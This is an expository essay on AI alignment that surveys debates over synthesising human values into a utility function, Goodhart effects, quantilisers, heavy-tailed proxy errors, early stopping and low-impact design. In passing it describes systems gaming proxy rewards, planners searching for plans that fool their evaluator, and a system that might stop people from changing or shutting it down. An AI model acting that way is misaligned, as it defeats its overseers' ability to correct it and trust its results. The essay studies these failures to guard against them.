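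People tend to underestimate how many things they care about, so the robot also has to correct their estimates. In Armstrong's story, they first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six. They stop at one in six, although their later complaints imply one in three. The robot notices that every estimate has been too low and raises its own to one in three. Avoiding an object was worth 1.7 turns at the old estimate and is worth 3.3 at the new one, so the robot now takes a route that crosses only one object.

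The final step of the argument is ordinary decision theory. If the system's probabilities reflect everything the designers know, then whatever makes the designers fear an outcome has already lowered that outcome's expected utility. The weak premise is that the probabilities can reflect everything the designers know. In the grid, the robot is uncertain about only one number. Real people might want at least one object of each kind to survive, or value some objects only in pairs, and Armstrong wants the system's model to allow for preferences that nobody has put into words.

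He admits this is hard. People once had no estimate of how fragile value is, because nobody had thought of the question. His own ideas, such as siren worlds, should have brought his best guess closer to what people want, but in practice each one raised his estimate of how much was missing. He thinks there is far more likely to be some human uncertainty that no AI could model than an indescribable hellworld.

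Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI alignment, asked what would happen if designers overlooked a terrible kind of computation and assigned it a value of 0 with certainty. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero, whatever evidence arrives later. Armstrong answered that this part of his proposal was an aspiration he had not yet developed. The robot's correction works only for a type of error that people have already made several times and noticed.

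### Knowing only that a proxy fails

Incomplete knowledge may still help. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* considers designers who know nothing about their proxy except that maximising it does harm. The true utility function is U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the difference between them. If every possible W is as likely as −W, the errors cancel out, and the expected value of U equals that of V under any policy. The agent then maximises V just as it would without any uncertainty.

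But people don't regard W and −W as equally likely. Suppose V counts the straight pieces of metal a factory produces and U counts the nails. Then W is the number of nails minus the number of pieces, which becomes hugely negative as the agent takes over the world's metal. If the error were −W, the true utility would be twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would want.

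To put this formally, let π* be the policy that maximises V, and let π₀ be some default policy. If the designers know that π₀ is better than π* by the true standard, then

E(W | π₀) − E(W | π*) > E(V | π*) − E(V | π₀).

The right-hand side is what the agent gains on the proxy by maximising it, and the error must be large enough to offset that gain. If some W meets this condition, −W doesn't, so the errors no longer cancel out and the agent no longer simply maximises V. The condition is strictest for the most powerful agents, since they gain the most on the proxy.

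A commenter pointed out that the condition concerns only π*, so the agent can switch to a very different, harmful policy that also scores extremely well on V. Suppose the default scores 0 on both V and W, while π* scores 10 on V and has an error W of either 20 or −20. If the agent knows that π* is worse than the default, the error must be −20, so π* is worth −10. Another policy scores 9.9 on V, and its error is also either 20 or −20. If the two errors are unrelated, its expected value is still 9.9, and the agent adopts it despite an even chance of disaster. The agent prefers the default only if the correlation between the two errors is above about 0.5.

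The commenter suggested a stronger assumption, that the default beats every policy that does too well on V. This might be useful, or it might only be a complicated way of telling the agent to stop at "good enough". Deciding where to stop is hard in any case, as another commenter showed. Suppose someone's true utility is x + 2y, but they have noticed only x, and x and y share a pool of 20 units. They start with x = 2 and y = 10, for a utility of 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the pool and brings utility to 30. After that, each extra unit of x takes a unit away from y, and utility falls to 20 when x reaches 20. If the pool had already been used up at the start, any increase in x would have done harm, and if it had been unlimited, none would. So someone can know that a proxy leaves out a value and still not know when to stop maximising the proxy.

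### How a mixture can sacrifice the right function

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, replied to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He asks why it would be safe to optimise a weighted sum of nearly right functions if it is unsafe to optimise any one of them. The sum is just another nearly right function, though it may withstand more optimisation before it fails.

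A mixture also gives the system only a weak incentive to hedge. A function's weight determines the rate at which the system trades it off against the others, and doesn't reserve it any share of the resources. Suppose the first of these three functions is the right one:

| Outcome | Right function (weight 0.30) | Second function (0.35) | Third function (0.35) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
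| Extreme | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Compromise | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The extreme outcome wins by 0.01, although it is worthless under the right function. Demski concludes from a first analysis that the right function needs a weight above one half to be sure of any influence. A weight just above one half guarantees little. If all scores run from 0 to 1 and some outcome scores 1 under the right function, which has weight w, then the mixture's top-scoring outcome scores at least 2 − 1/w under the right function. That minimum is 0.04 for a weight of 0.51, 0.33 for 0.6 and 0.89 for 0.9.

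Demski expects real cases to be better than this worst case, because functions get a substantial weight only by fitting the same human judgements, so they should overlap. He doesn't say how much overlap would be enough, but a simple bound gives an idea. If the right function has weight w and some outcome scores at least c under every function, then the outcome that maximises the mixture scores at least 1 − (1 − c)/w under the right function. With w = 0.30, this guarantees nothing if c is 0.69, but guarantees a score of 0.67 if c is 0.9. So maximising the mixture preserves most of the value under even a fairly low-weight function, provided some outcome is close to the best possible under every function.

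Under strong optimisation, such a future may not exist. The functions agree mainly about ordinary plans, on which people have given feedback, and there are far more strange plans than ordinary ones. Unless an ordinary plan already reaches the highest possible scores, the search will move on to strange ones, and it may find plans that most of the functions score far above any ordinary plan but that one of them scores terribly. In reply to a commenter, Demski explained that such a plan can win without the system having ruled out any of the hypotheses that score it badly, because the other hypotheses can outweigh them.

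Mixtures do correct some mistakes. Another commenter imagined designers who mistake a brain chemical for happiness, so their AI fills the universe with drugged rats. If they give half the weight to a different measure of well-being, the AI has a reason to look for real happiness, which raises both scores because it also produces some of the chemical. The commenter admitted that with so bad a mistake, half the universe might still end up full of drugged rats. Demski answered that an outcome that serves two functions may take more resources than one that serves either alone. A machine that values paperclips and staples equally won't necessarily make an object that works as both, since it may get a higher total by making only whichever takes fewer resources.

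Armstrong objected that the one-half argument holds only if the right function is roughly linear in resources. If value is fragile, meaning that losing a key variable sharply reduces it, he expects the right function to lose little. Suppose the right function has a weight of 0.30 and scores 1 if friendship gets at least 5% of all resources and 0 otherwise. The other functions score in proportion to the resources left for them. Supplying the 5% lowers the mixture's score by 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 and raises it by 0.30, so the system supplies it, and would do so at any weight above about 5%. However, if the right function were the square root of friendship's share, with the same 0.30 weight, the system would give friendship only 4.6% of resources, and the function would reach 21% of its maximum.

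The objection therefore works for values that take few resources to secure. It doesn't remove the case in the table, where the loss is already total, but it makes such cases less likely, because preventing the loss usually lowers the other functions' scores only slightly. The objection fails for Nadia's captive friends. A function that counts hours in their company scores higher because they can't leave, so setting aside a small share of the resources doesn't protect their freedom.

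Armstrong accepts that designers must supply information of this kind about the shape of human values. Demski agreed that some further assumption was necessary, but he preferred one about how the system learned the functions. He also noted that decision theory does not require the sacrifice. Under a weighted product, the extreme outcome scores zero and the system chooses the compromise, though he expected that rule to have problems of its own.

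### Calibration and realisability

Demski's other objections concern how the system arrives at its weights. He withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional Goodhart effect, in which selection favours overestimates. The usual correction for the optimiser's curse depends on having the right prior, which designers can't assume they have.

He thinks calibration does more to solve this problem. A system is calibrated if the options it values at, for example, 0.8 turn out to be worth 0.8 on average. Suppose that options with estimates above 0.99 have turned out to be worth only 0.5. A calibrated learner marks down all such estimates, and the options it ranks highest are then those with estimates around 0.989. A Bayesian system can observe the same bias indefinitely without correcting it if none of its hypotheses describes the bias.

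Nadia's evenings show how this can happen. Suppose a system considers only two hypotheses, that she chooses company on 80% of evenings or on 20%, when in fact she does so on half of them. Every evening in company multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 4, and every evening alone divides them by 4. Once she has spent five more evenings in company than alone, the system is 99.9% sure of the first hypothesis. Later it may become just as sure of the second, and it never settles on either. Adding a third hypothesis, that she chooses company on 50% of evenings, would solve the problem. After a hundred evenly divided evenings, the evidence would favour it over either of the others by about five billion to one.

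The system with two hypotheses fails because neither is correct. Bayesian methods often need to assume realisability, meaning that the correct hypothesis is among those considered, to give strong guarantees, including calibration. Demski doubts that this assumption holds, because the world is much more complicated than any explicit set of hypotheses in a system that is a small part of that world.

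Other methods can achieve calibration without realisability, but calibration can't protect against extremes. A system learns about its biases from cases that come up often, so an optimiser entering an extreme situation for the first time has no record of its errors there.

Armstrong accepted that his approach needs realisability, but argued that his project has it by construction. Once the designers have fixed their normative assumptions, the function that the process constructs must be among the candidates, provided the set of candidates is large enough for the designers to be confident that it omits nothing.

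This seems logically correct, and it answers the worry that there is no true function to include. But the condition is very hard to meet, because a real system can consider only a tiny part of such a set. The "right" function here also means whatever the process produces, so it can still fail by standards the process left out. Armstrong later accepted in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that the Goodhart problem always remains if key variables are missing. He gives this as his reason for studying model splintering, which might let a system add variables as its knowledge grows.

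Demski said he might not have fully absorbed the point about construction. He still thought that methods that don't assume realisability would make the construction more robust, partly because designers may have to work without an enormous set of candidates.

A commenter proposed a weaker condition. The system needn't include our actual preferences, as long as every plan they would veto would also be vetoed by at least one candidate in the set. This would protect people if each candidate had a veto, but in a mixture the other candidates can outweigh the one that rejects the plan. Armstrong suggested instead that designers need not foresee every future problem if they can define something that will recognise problems when they arise. That is much easier, but siren worlds are the cases in which recognition fails.

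### When no fact settles the weights

The discussion so far has assumed that one function is right and that the system doesn't know which. If U_H is constructed, it is unclear what the system could be uncertain about. In his exchange with Dai, Armstrong therefore distinguished uncertainty, which more knowledge of the world can remove, from what he calls fuzziness. Fuzziness is a way of resolving an ambiguity that would remain even if the system knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains.

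Armstrong gives the example of a person who has never thought about population ethics, which asks, among other things, whether a larger population is better than a smaller, happier one. The system runs a hundred reasonable simulations that introduce the person to the subject in slightly different ways. In 45 of them the person ends up caring about total well-being, in 15 about average well-being, and in 40 about a compromise between the two. There is nothing more to find out about the person's potential opinions. The designers could choose total well-being because it was the most common result, add the three theories with weights of 45, 15 and 40, give them equal weight, or combine them with a soft minimum. Armstrong considers all of these valid, because nobody has defined how to resolve such a case.

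This weakens the argument for a mixture. If each weight is the probability that a function is correct, decision theory gives good reasons to multiply each function by its weight and add the results. If 45, 15 and 40 are only how often the simulations ended in certain ways, those reasons no longer apply, and a weighted sum is just one possible compromise. On this second reading, the example with weights of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35 has no true function to sacrifice, but the extreme outcome is still worthless according to a function that represents three-tenths of the person's potential opinions. That seems a good reason to prefer a soft minimum or a product.

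Armstrong partly revised his original thesis in response. He had written that the important thing was to model his uncertainty and overconfidence correctly. He now said it was to model his fuzziness and his wishes about how an AI should extrapolate from his judgements, including errors he would want it to recognise as such. He also told Dai that no Bayesian framework described well how an AI draws workable boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable worlds.

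These wishes can conflict with what people say. Armstrong imagines training a program to recognise dogs from photographs that people have labelled. One photograph shows your close friend holding a sign that says the friend will go free if you label the picture as a dog. Many people would label it that way, but a good classifier should not. Similarly, a system that modelled our wishes correctly would have had to treat adversarial examples (images altered to fool a classifier) as a problem before anyone had thought of them.

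Dai objected that permanent fuzziness could be extremely wasteful, because the system would keep using resources on values that people might have had but don't. Armstrong accepts some waste to avoid a worse failure, especially since he thinks human values have diminishing returns. The size of the loss depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If half of all resources go to things the person doesn't care about, the person loses half the attainable value when value is proportional to resources, and 29% when it rises with the square root of resources. If value rises with the logarithm of the number of units, and there are 10²⁰ units, the loss is only 1.5%.

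### Procedures for choosing procedures

Somebody still has to choose the hundred simulations, decide which presentations are reasonable, and pick a rule for combining the results. Designers who are unsure how to do this can average over several methods, but then they need weights for those methods. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, also by Demski, describes the same regress for systems that learn values. Designers who can't write down a perfect objective can have a system learn it, but the learning process needs an objective too, which will also be imperfect.

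The regress is fairly harmless when people disagree only about weights. Suppose one method gives the adding rule a weight of 10% and another gives it 90%. The designers can't agree on how far to trust each method, but every proposal gives each method between 40% and 60% of the trust. The adding rule's final weight then lies between 42% and 58%, and another level of disagreement of the same size would narrow the range to between 48.4% and 51.6%. But if every method leaves out one of the person's values, adding more levels won't restore it. More averaging also can't settle whether to average at all.

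Demski responds to the regress with a research agenda, set out in *Learning Normativity* (2020). By normativity he means correct behaviour, roughly what people express with the word "should". His main example is how children learn a language. They hear many mistakes, but come to recognise them as mistakes. People judge correct usage better than they produce it, and they can state some rules of grammar but not all of them. Almost everyone learns to speak, even though common usage, explicit rules and a teacher's corrections are useful but not completely reliable evidence about what is correct.

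An AI that learned values in this way would treat every piece of human feedback as possibly mistaken, and could later reinterpret it. It would also learn at every level at once, from what people value to how to learn what they value, and so on upwards. People can give feedback on only a few of these levels, so what the AI learns at one level must carry over to the others. Otherwise the AI would stay very uncertain about the higher levels, which would make learning at the lower levels almost impossible.

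Demski also wants people to be able to correct how the system thinks. For example, more rewards can't refute the hypothesis that reward comes from a button being pressed, but people could tell the system that this is the wrong kind of explanation. The system should then generalise from the correction, because nobody can inspect every hypothesis. The corrections must also apply to all of the system's thinking, since a separate supervising part that nobody could correct would recreate the original problem.

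It isn't clear that any system can meet all these requirements together. Each hypothesis would have to include claims about how to judge hypotheses, including itself, and Demski suspects that updating such beliefs would violate Bayes' rule. In his first attempt at a formal version, learned components repeatedly select their successors until further rounds change nothing. He found two serious faults in this version. It fixes the meaning of each piece of feedback on receipt, and a harmful initial component can introduce subtle errors into its successors and then disappear before anyone can object to it.

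Rohin Shah doubted that people can give good feedback at high levels, because they often overlook considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. He also thought that an AI with a reasonable idea of how to be helpful might be good enough, which would make the full hierarchy unnecessary but would not give Armstrong what he needs. Demski sees his own agenda as groundwork for Armstrong's, since Armstrong's argument depends on giving a system the right prior information and nobody knows how to provide all of it.

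### An agent that can keep learning

Many of these examples, including Armstrong's robot in its row of squares, assume that the system has stopped learning. Shah commented that if an agent can gather information about the true reward, it is almost always worse to optimise the most likely reward, or the current average, as a fixed proxy. Suppose that the robot has 100 turns and can use the first to ask which end is correct. If the left end has a 50.1% chance of being correct, and we ignore travel time, the robot's expected score is 50.1 points if it goes left at once and 99 if it asks first. An agent that compares whole plans, including plans that begin with a question, will rank asking first higher. Armstrong agreed that a system which treats its learning as finished when it isn't will go wrong.

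Learning would also help in the case with three functions. Suppose that some outcome scores 1 under the right function. If the system could find out whether that function was right, it could choose either this outcome or the extreme one, and expect a score of 1 instead of 0.70. It would therefore give up as much as 0.30 to find out. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argued that this largely removes the Goodhart worry, because the system has most reason to ask when plausible functions disagree strongly about a plan. Another added that people could finish reflecting on their values in very little time by cosmic standards. A century's delay would use up about a ten-millionth of a billion-year future.

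Demski replied that the value of information is limited. The system won't use up a galaxy to study finer details of what people want, and eventually no evidence it can gather will distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. It will then optimise a mixture of those hypotheses with all its power. Learning will have removed many errors by then, but the remaining utility functions will agree mainly on questions people could answer, most of which concern everyday situations.

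Learning also depends on what the weights represent. If they represent uncertainty, the system has a reason to help Nadia work out what she wants, because it can use her conclusions to decide what to aim for. If the weights are final, her conclusions make no difference to its goal. Dai thought such a system would even try to stop people from resolving their own doubts, since they might then want to change its utility function or shut it down. In his view, people's safety would depend mostly on whatever allowed them to shut the system down.

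Demski suspects that representing uncertainty, however accurately, justifies only a limited amount of optimisation, and that designers can safely allow more as they become more certain of the utility function. He finds this property in quantilisers, which choose at random from the better options in a trusted set instead of always taking the best.

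## Limiting the optimisation, or doing without a utility function

If no synthesis can withstand unlimited optimisation, as Demski suspects, designers can limit the optimisation to what their synthesis can withstand. They then don't have to find the errors in U_H, but they do need a set of mostly harmless options and a rule that keeps the system's choices close to that set. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a rule in 2015 and called a system that follows it a quantiliser.

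### How a quantiliser works

A quantiliser has a utility function, a fraction q, and a base distribution that gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. The quantiliser ranks the actions by utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total base probability of q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the human. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions that a human might take.

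Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. Actions outside the top fraction have Q(a) = 0, and those inside become at most 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let C(a) be an action's hidden cost, the harm that the utility function misses, and suppose it is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)C(a).

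The left side is the quantiliser's expected hidden harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. A quantiliser that picks from the best 10% of actions therefore does at most ten times as much hidden harm, on average, as the human whose actions it samples. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose a thoughtful friend plans Nadia's week, and the base distribution is how likely the friend is to suggest each plan. The system scores each plan by the hours of company it provides. Ordinary plans have scores spread evenly from 0 to 20 and do no hidden harm. The friend also has a one-in-a-million chance of suggesting locking the guests in, which scores 30 and has a hidden harm of 10,000.

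| q | Chance of captivity | Average score | Expected hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 18.9 |
| 0.03 | 1 in 30,000 | 19.7 | 0.33 | 19.4 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 18.9 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 20.0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Maximiser | Certain | 30 | 10,000 | −9,970 |

Almost all the benefit of optimisation comes from the first, mild selection, while the hidden cost keeps growing as q falls.

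A common objection to any system that aims for "good enough" is that it might build a maximiser to do the job for it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, replies that a quantiliser will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution.

Developers of chatbots usually limit training differently, by subtracting from the reward a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the original one. This divergence is the average, over the trained policy's choices, of the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to make each choice than the original policy. *Explained simply quantilizers* mentions this penalty but presents Taylor's optimality theorem as the more important contribution. By this theorem, if all we know about the hidden cost is its average under the base distribution, no other strategy has a better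 guarantee than a quantiliser.

In Nadia's week, a policy that raises the chance of captivity from one in a million to 1%, and otherwise follows the friend's habits, has a KL divergence of only 0.08. The quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a much larger divergence, 2.3, but its chance of captivity is only one in 100,000. The KL penalty limits the average change, so it can still allow one rare action to become far more likely, and a system will accept the small penalty if its proxy overrates that action enough.

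### How much selection a synthesis can bear

The net value in the example is about 20 − 10q − k/q, where k is the expected hidden cost under the base distribution. It is highest when q = √(k/10), or about 3% for k = 0.01. If the designers questioned Nadia further and improved the score until k fell to 0.0001, the best q would be about 0.3%. Reducing the hidden cost a hundredfold would let them select ten times more strictly.

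This property appeals to Demski in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. Unlimited optimisation would be safe only if k were exactly zero. He calls his view an intuition that may be wrong, and would like to understand why if it is. He also values the randomness. An adversary who knows which action a system will take can put all the hidden harm in that action, but can't do this to a system that chooses randomly among many actions.

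### Costs of the limit

The bound holds only if plans can have hidden costs but no hidden benefits. Suppose a tenth of the friend's plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000, perhaps because they leave Nadia time for something the score ignores, and another tenth have a hidden cost of 1,000. The average hidden cost is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But if the harmful tenth scores highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses only from those plans.

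Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which strategy has the best guarantee, depending on whether hidden benefits and losses are limited. If hidden benefits have an upper limit, quantilising has the best guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but benefits don't, either maximising or imitating is better. If neither has a limit, only imitating offers any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that a fully general, autonomous system falls into the last case, because its actions can have enormous unforeseen benefits and losses. It leaves open whether any really important task is narrow enough for quantilising to be the best choice.

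Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a pinball player could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilisers by the designer's true standard. However, a quantiliser clearly beat imitation in only one task, in which a simulated one-legged robot hops forward. In pinball, the only task where the theory gives a guarantee, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. They learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the true quantiliser. These results support limiting the search, but they give little reason to expect quantilisers to do much better than a good imitation.

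The inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q limits successes as well as disasters. If a human researcher has a one in a million chance of finding a cure, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance. To solve most problems that people can't already solve with some luck, a quantiliser would need a q so small that the bound gives very little protection against disasters.

The source of the base distribution also matters. Human behaviour is a reasonable source for everyday decisions, since people usually avoid disasters even when they can't say what they are avoiding. But nobody has experience of reorganising a civilisation, so there is no record of people doing it safely. A model predicting what people would do in that situation would have to extrapolate, much as the synthesis procedure does.

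Repeated choices weaken the bound further. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps and a human takes each one a tenth of the time, so the human completes the plan once in a million attempts. If each step is also the highest-scoring option when it comes up, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that makes a fresh choice at each step completes the plan every time. If it chooses the whole sequence at once, the original bound applies again and the chance is at most one in 100,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows how to compute good policies for long sequences efficiently, but it treats the hidden harm as an unknown penalty in the reward at each step. A harm that arises only from a combination of steps fits this assumption only if the system's state description records the earlier steps.

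A limited system may also lose to an unlimited one. If two companies compete on a measure that customers can see, the company that selects harder will score better. In Nadia's example, lowering q from 0.03 to 0.01 raises the visible score by 0.2 and the hidden cost by 0.67, so loosening the limit looks like an improvement to anyone watching the score. Designers who want to keep q high would probably need rules or agreements that also bind their rivals.

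### When errors overwhelm the search

Since limits have drawbacks, it would be useful to know when designers can do without them. Let a proxy be the sum of the true value V and an error X. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* examines how the expected value of V changes as we select for ever higher proxy scores, and shows that the result depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

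Normally distributed errors have light tails. Fewer than 1% of the errors above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. An extreme score is therefore very unlikely to come from error alone, so an option with an extreme score usually has a fairly high true value too. If the error is independent of V and has a lighter tail than an exponential distribution, the expected value of V rises without limit as the selection gets stronger, provided V itself has no upper limit.

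When errors have heavy tails, larger errors are not much rarer than large ones. Suppose an error exceeds x in size with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Then about half of the errors larger than 4 are also larger than 5. If a million options have normally distributed true values with a standard deviation of 1, the largest positive error will typically be about 90, and the option with that error will almost certainly rank first. That option's true value will average less than 0.05, little better than a random pick. If the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation as these heavy-tailed errors, the winner's true value would average about 2.4.

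"When is Goodhart catastrophic?" outlines a more general result and leaves the proof to a follow-up post. If the error has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected value of V rises at first but eventually falls back to the average for an option chosen at random.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between the goal and the measure among the top-scoring options. With normally distributed errors, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, as in the paper's example of 1/x³, the correlation becomes negative, so selecting harder lowers the true value. A good option can get a fairly high score with a small error, but the very highest scores need a huge error, which an average option is just as likely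 to have.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough warning for power-law errors, based on the overall correlation ρ between goal and measure. Selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be harmful. This threshold is just under half of the options at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no synthesis based on interviews about salaries and friends will reach.

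Keeping every part of U_H between 0 and 1 gives the error light tails by ruling out huge errors, but these results also assume that the error is independent of the true value. "When is Goodhart catastrophic?" acknowledges that this assumption is false in real life, because ambitious plans both matter more and are harder to evaluate. Even a bounded error can put the worst future first, since captive friends might score 1 where the true value is 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where errors average zero at every level of true value but have their thickest tails where the true value is lowest. Strong selection then makes the expected true value fall without limit. Siren worlds have this structure, because a terrible world that hides its faults can receive the most exaggerated score.

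A commenter on the post suggested another remedy, averaging many independent evaluations. With the 1/x³ tail, averaging 100 evaluations makes a large error of any given size about 10,000 times rarer, but a search 10,000 times larger will find one again. Taking the median would work much better, because it would be badly wrong only if about half of the evaluations were badly wrong in the same direction. Both remedies need independent evaluations, which the commenter thought would be very hard to achieve.

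### Stopping before the true reward falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy reward that doesn't depend on tails. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. This makes each policy a point in a high-dimensional space, where the possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, so the difference between the proxy and the true reward can be measured by the angle between them.

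Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between proxy and true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too, at least until the policy reaches one of the flat sides. The policy must then move along that side, which may lower the true reward even though it still raises the proxy. Each further side forces another turn away from the proxy's direction, so longer training is riskier.

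Suppose the designers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. Once that sum exceeds 90°, the true reward may be falling. The proxy rises in proportion to cos φ, so the sum passes 90° when the proxy's rate of increase, per unit of distance, drops below sin θ times its maximum. For θ = 30°, training should stop when the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate.

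The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs in small artificial environments. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it also stopped many runs that further training would have improved, and lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops training as soon as the reward under any reward function within the angle would start to fall.

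If the true angle θ is larger than the designers estimate, this method can produce a result as bad as unlimited optimisation. For U_H, they could use the largest angle between plausible syntheses, and stop optimising as soon as any of these syntheses began to lose value. But the angle has to cover every state the system can reach, so close agreement between syntheses about everyday situations doesn't show that it is small.

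More recent work suggests that no general stopping point exists. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), stopping at the peak would capture a large gain with one of the two proxies, but with the other it would be best not to train at all. Errors in judging the very best answers, the subject of *Chasing the Tail* (2025), make stopping late especially risky.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the stopping rule to decide when to collect more information about the true reward. The designers would pause, ask Nadia about the situations that now matter, revise the proxy and continue. They would have to repeat this, because further training can exploit a revised proxy too, as it did in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026). The pauses would also have to come before any irreversible harm.

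### Whether the target should be a utility function

These methods limit how far a system maximises a utility function, but some critics think designers shouldn't start from such a function at all. One commenter on Armstrong's agenda accepted that alignment needs a formal synthesis, but doubted that it should produce a utility function. Suppose designers have a test for whether a system is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. The test scores ways of making decisions. To use it in a utility function, the designers must convert it into scores for states of the world, and the system must then work back from states to decisions. Each conversion can introduce errors, and a very capable system may exploit connections that the designers never noticed. The same commenter acknowledged that the conversion might also keep the goal stable as the system becomes more intelligent.

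Another commenter proposed that a language model could imitate a team of human researchers well enough to solve AI safety without time pressure. The imitations' preferences would not need to be more stable than the researchers' own. This is in effect a quantiliser with q = 1. "When to use quantilization" describes imitation as theoretically safe even when hidden costs and benefits have no limit, but predicts that it will produce thinking that is faster than ours but not better.

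In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly for aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. A system that helped Nadia find a job would follow the norms of a good careers adviser, including honesty and respect for her decisions, and would not need a ranking of all possible futures. This removes much of the danger of extreme optimisation, because an adviser's role gives it no reason to reorganise the world. But people developed these norms for advisers with human abilities, and extending them to a much more powerful adviser raises the same doubts as extending Nadia's preferences.

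Proposals like these have to answer Armstrong's argument that preferences which don't form a utility function are unstable. The argument is good against circular preferences but weaker against gaps in preferences. Suppose Nadia can't rank the bank job and the school job, and slightly better pay at the bank doesn't change that. She might swap the better-paid bank job for the school job, later swap the school job for the ordinary bank job, and end up worse off. She can avoid this without ranking the bank against the school if she never accepts an option worse than one she has already given up.

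So the pressure towards a complete utility function is weaker than Armstrong suggests, at least for an agent that remembers its past choices. His argument still matters, because human preferences contain contradictions as well as gaps. If powerful systems are going to change how people think, somebody should consider what those preferences will become. But this is a reason to choose something stable, which might be a fixed set of norms, and it doesn't show that a system should search for the future that a utility function ranks highest.

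Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to that kind of search in 2022. He argued against building an agent from a planner that looks for whatever plan an evaluator scores highest. However good the evaluator is, the planner has an incentive to find plans that fool it, so the design sets the two against each other. Most people don't treat their own values this way. Someone who cares about their friend Nadia thinks of things she would enjoy, and doesn't search every imaginable future for the one that would most convince them she was happy. If they suspected that a plan only seemed good because of a flaw in their own judgement, they would count that against it.

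On this view, values shape which plans an agent thinks of and how far it searches, as well as how it compares plans. The values can then be imperfect in strange situations without causing a disaster, because the agent isn't searching for situations where they fail.

Turner's argument shows that an intelligent agent need not be an extreme optimiser of an evaluation. It's less clear that designers can build an agent that isn't one. They would have to train it to care about Nadia herself and not about some sign of her approval, and training can reward both equally. An agent that considers many plans and picks the one it likes best will also tend to favour plans it has mistakenly overrated, though much less strongly than a system that searches every plan. Competition may push it to consider more plans. Its concern for Nadia also has to extend to situations unlike any in its training.

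### Safety methods that still need some values

Armstrong also argues, in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, that designers can't entirely avoid specifying human values by building a "low-impact" AI, because no system can have a low impact according to every possible utility function. He imagines engineers who announce such an AI with four possible outputs. Three turn on coloured lights, and the fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light. The war is obviously the high-impact option, but a utility function that assigned an enormous loss to yellow light in that room would rank the war as having the lower impact.

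Every action is irreversible in some physical sense, and its effects spread indefinitely, so a definition of low impact must specify which changes matter. People want a cleaning robot to preserve the vases but don't mind if it disturbs the air currents, and that distinction can't be drawn from physics alone. Armstrong thinks the same problem affects corrigibility and systems that only answer questions, because designers must specify which behaviour counts as safe.

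He also argues that this is easier than building a full U_H. People who disagree deeply about morality mostly agree that a low-impact robot shouldn't smash vases, so a simplified set of preferences could serve all of them. A recent design for a corrigible agent uses a similarly short list, with separate utility functions for deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and a limited task, in strict order of priority.

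One commenter thought Armstrong was demanding something close to mathematical certainty. The commenter argued that programmers often find workable solutions to problems that are impossible to solve in full generality, and that an AI with sensible concepts would probably never treat hatred of yellow light as a reasonable goal. Armstrong replied that the point of his post was to define "reasonable", at least to some extent. Another commenter thought Armstrong had framed the argument wrongly, because a designer can measure how much an action changes the ability to achieve goals, rather than how much it changes the goals' scores. A war damages the ability to pursue almost any goal, while a yellow light affects very few. This approach reduces the need for a full list of values, but designers still have to decide whose abilities count and how to compare damage to different goals.

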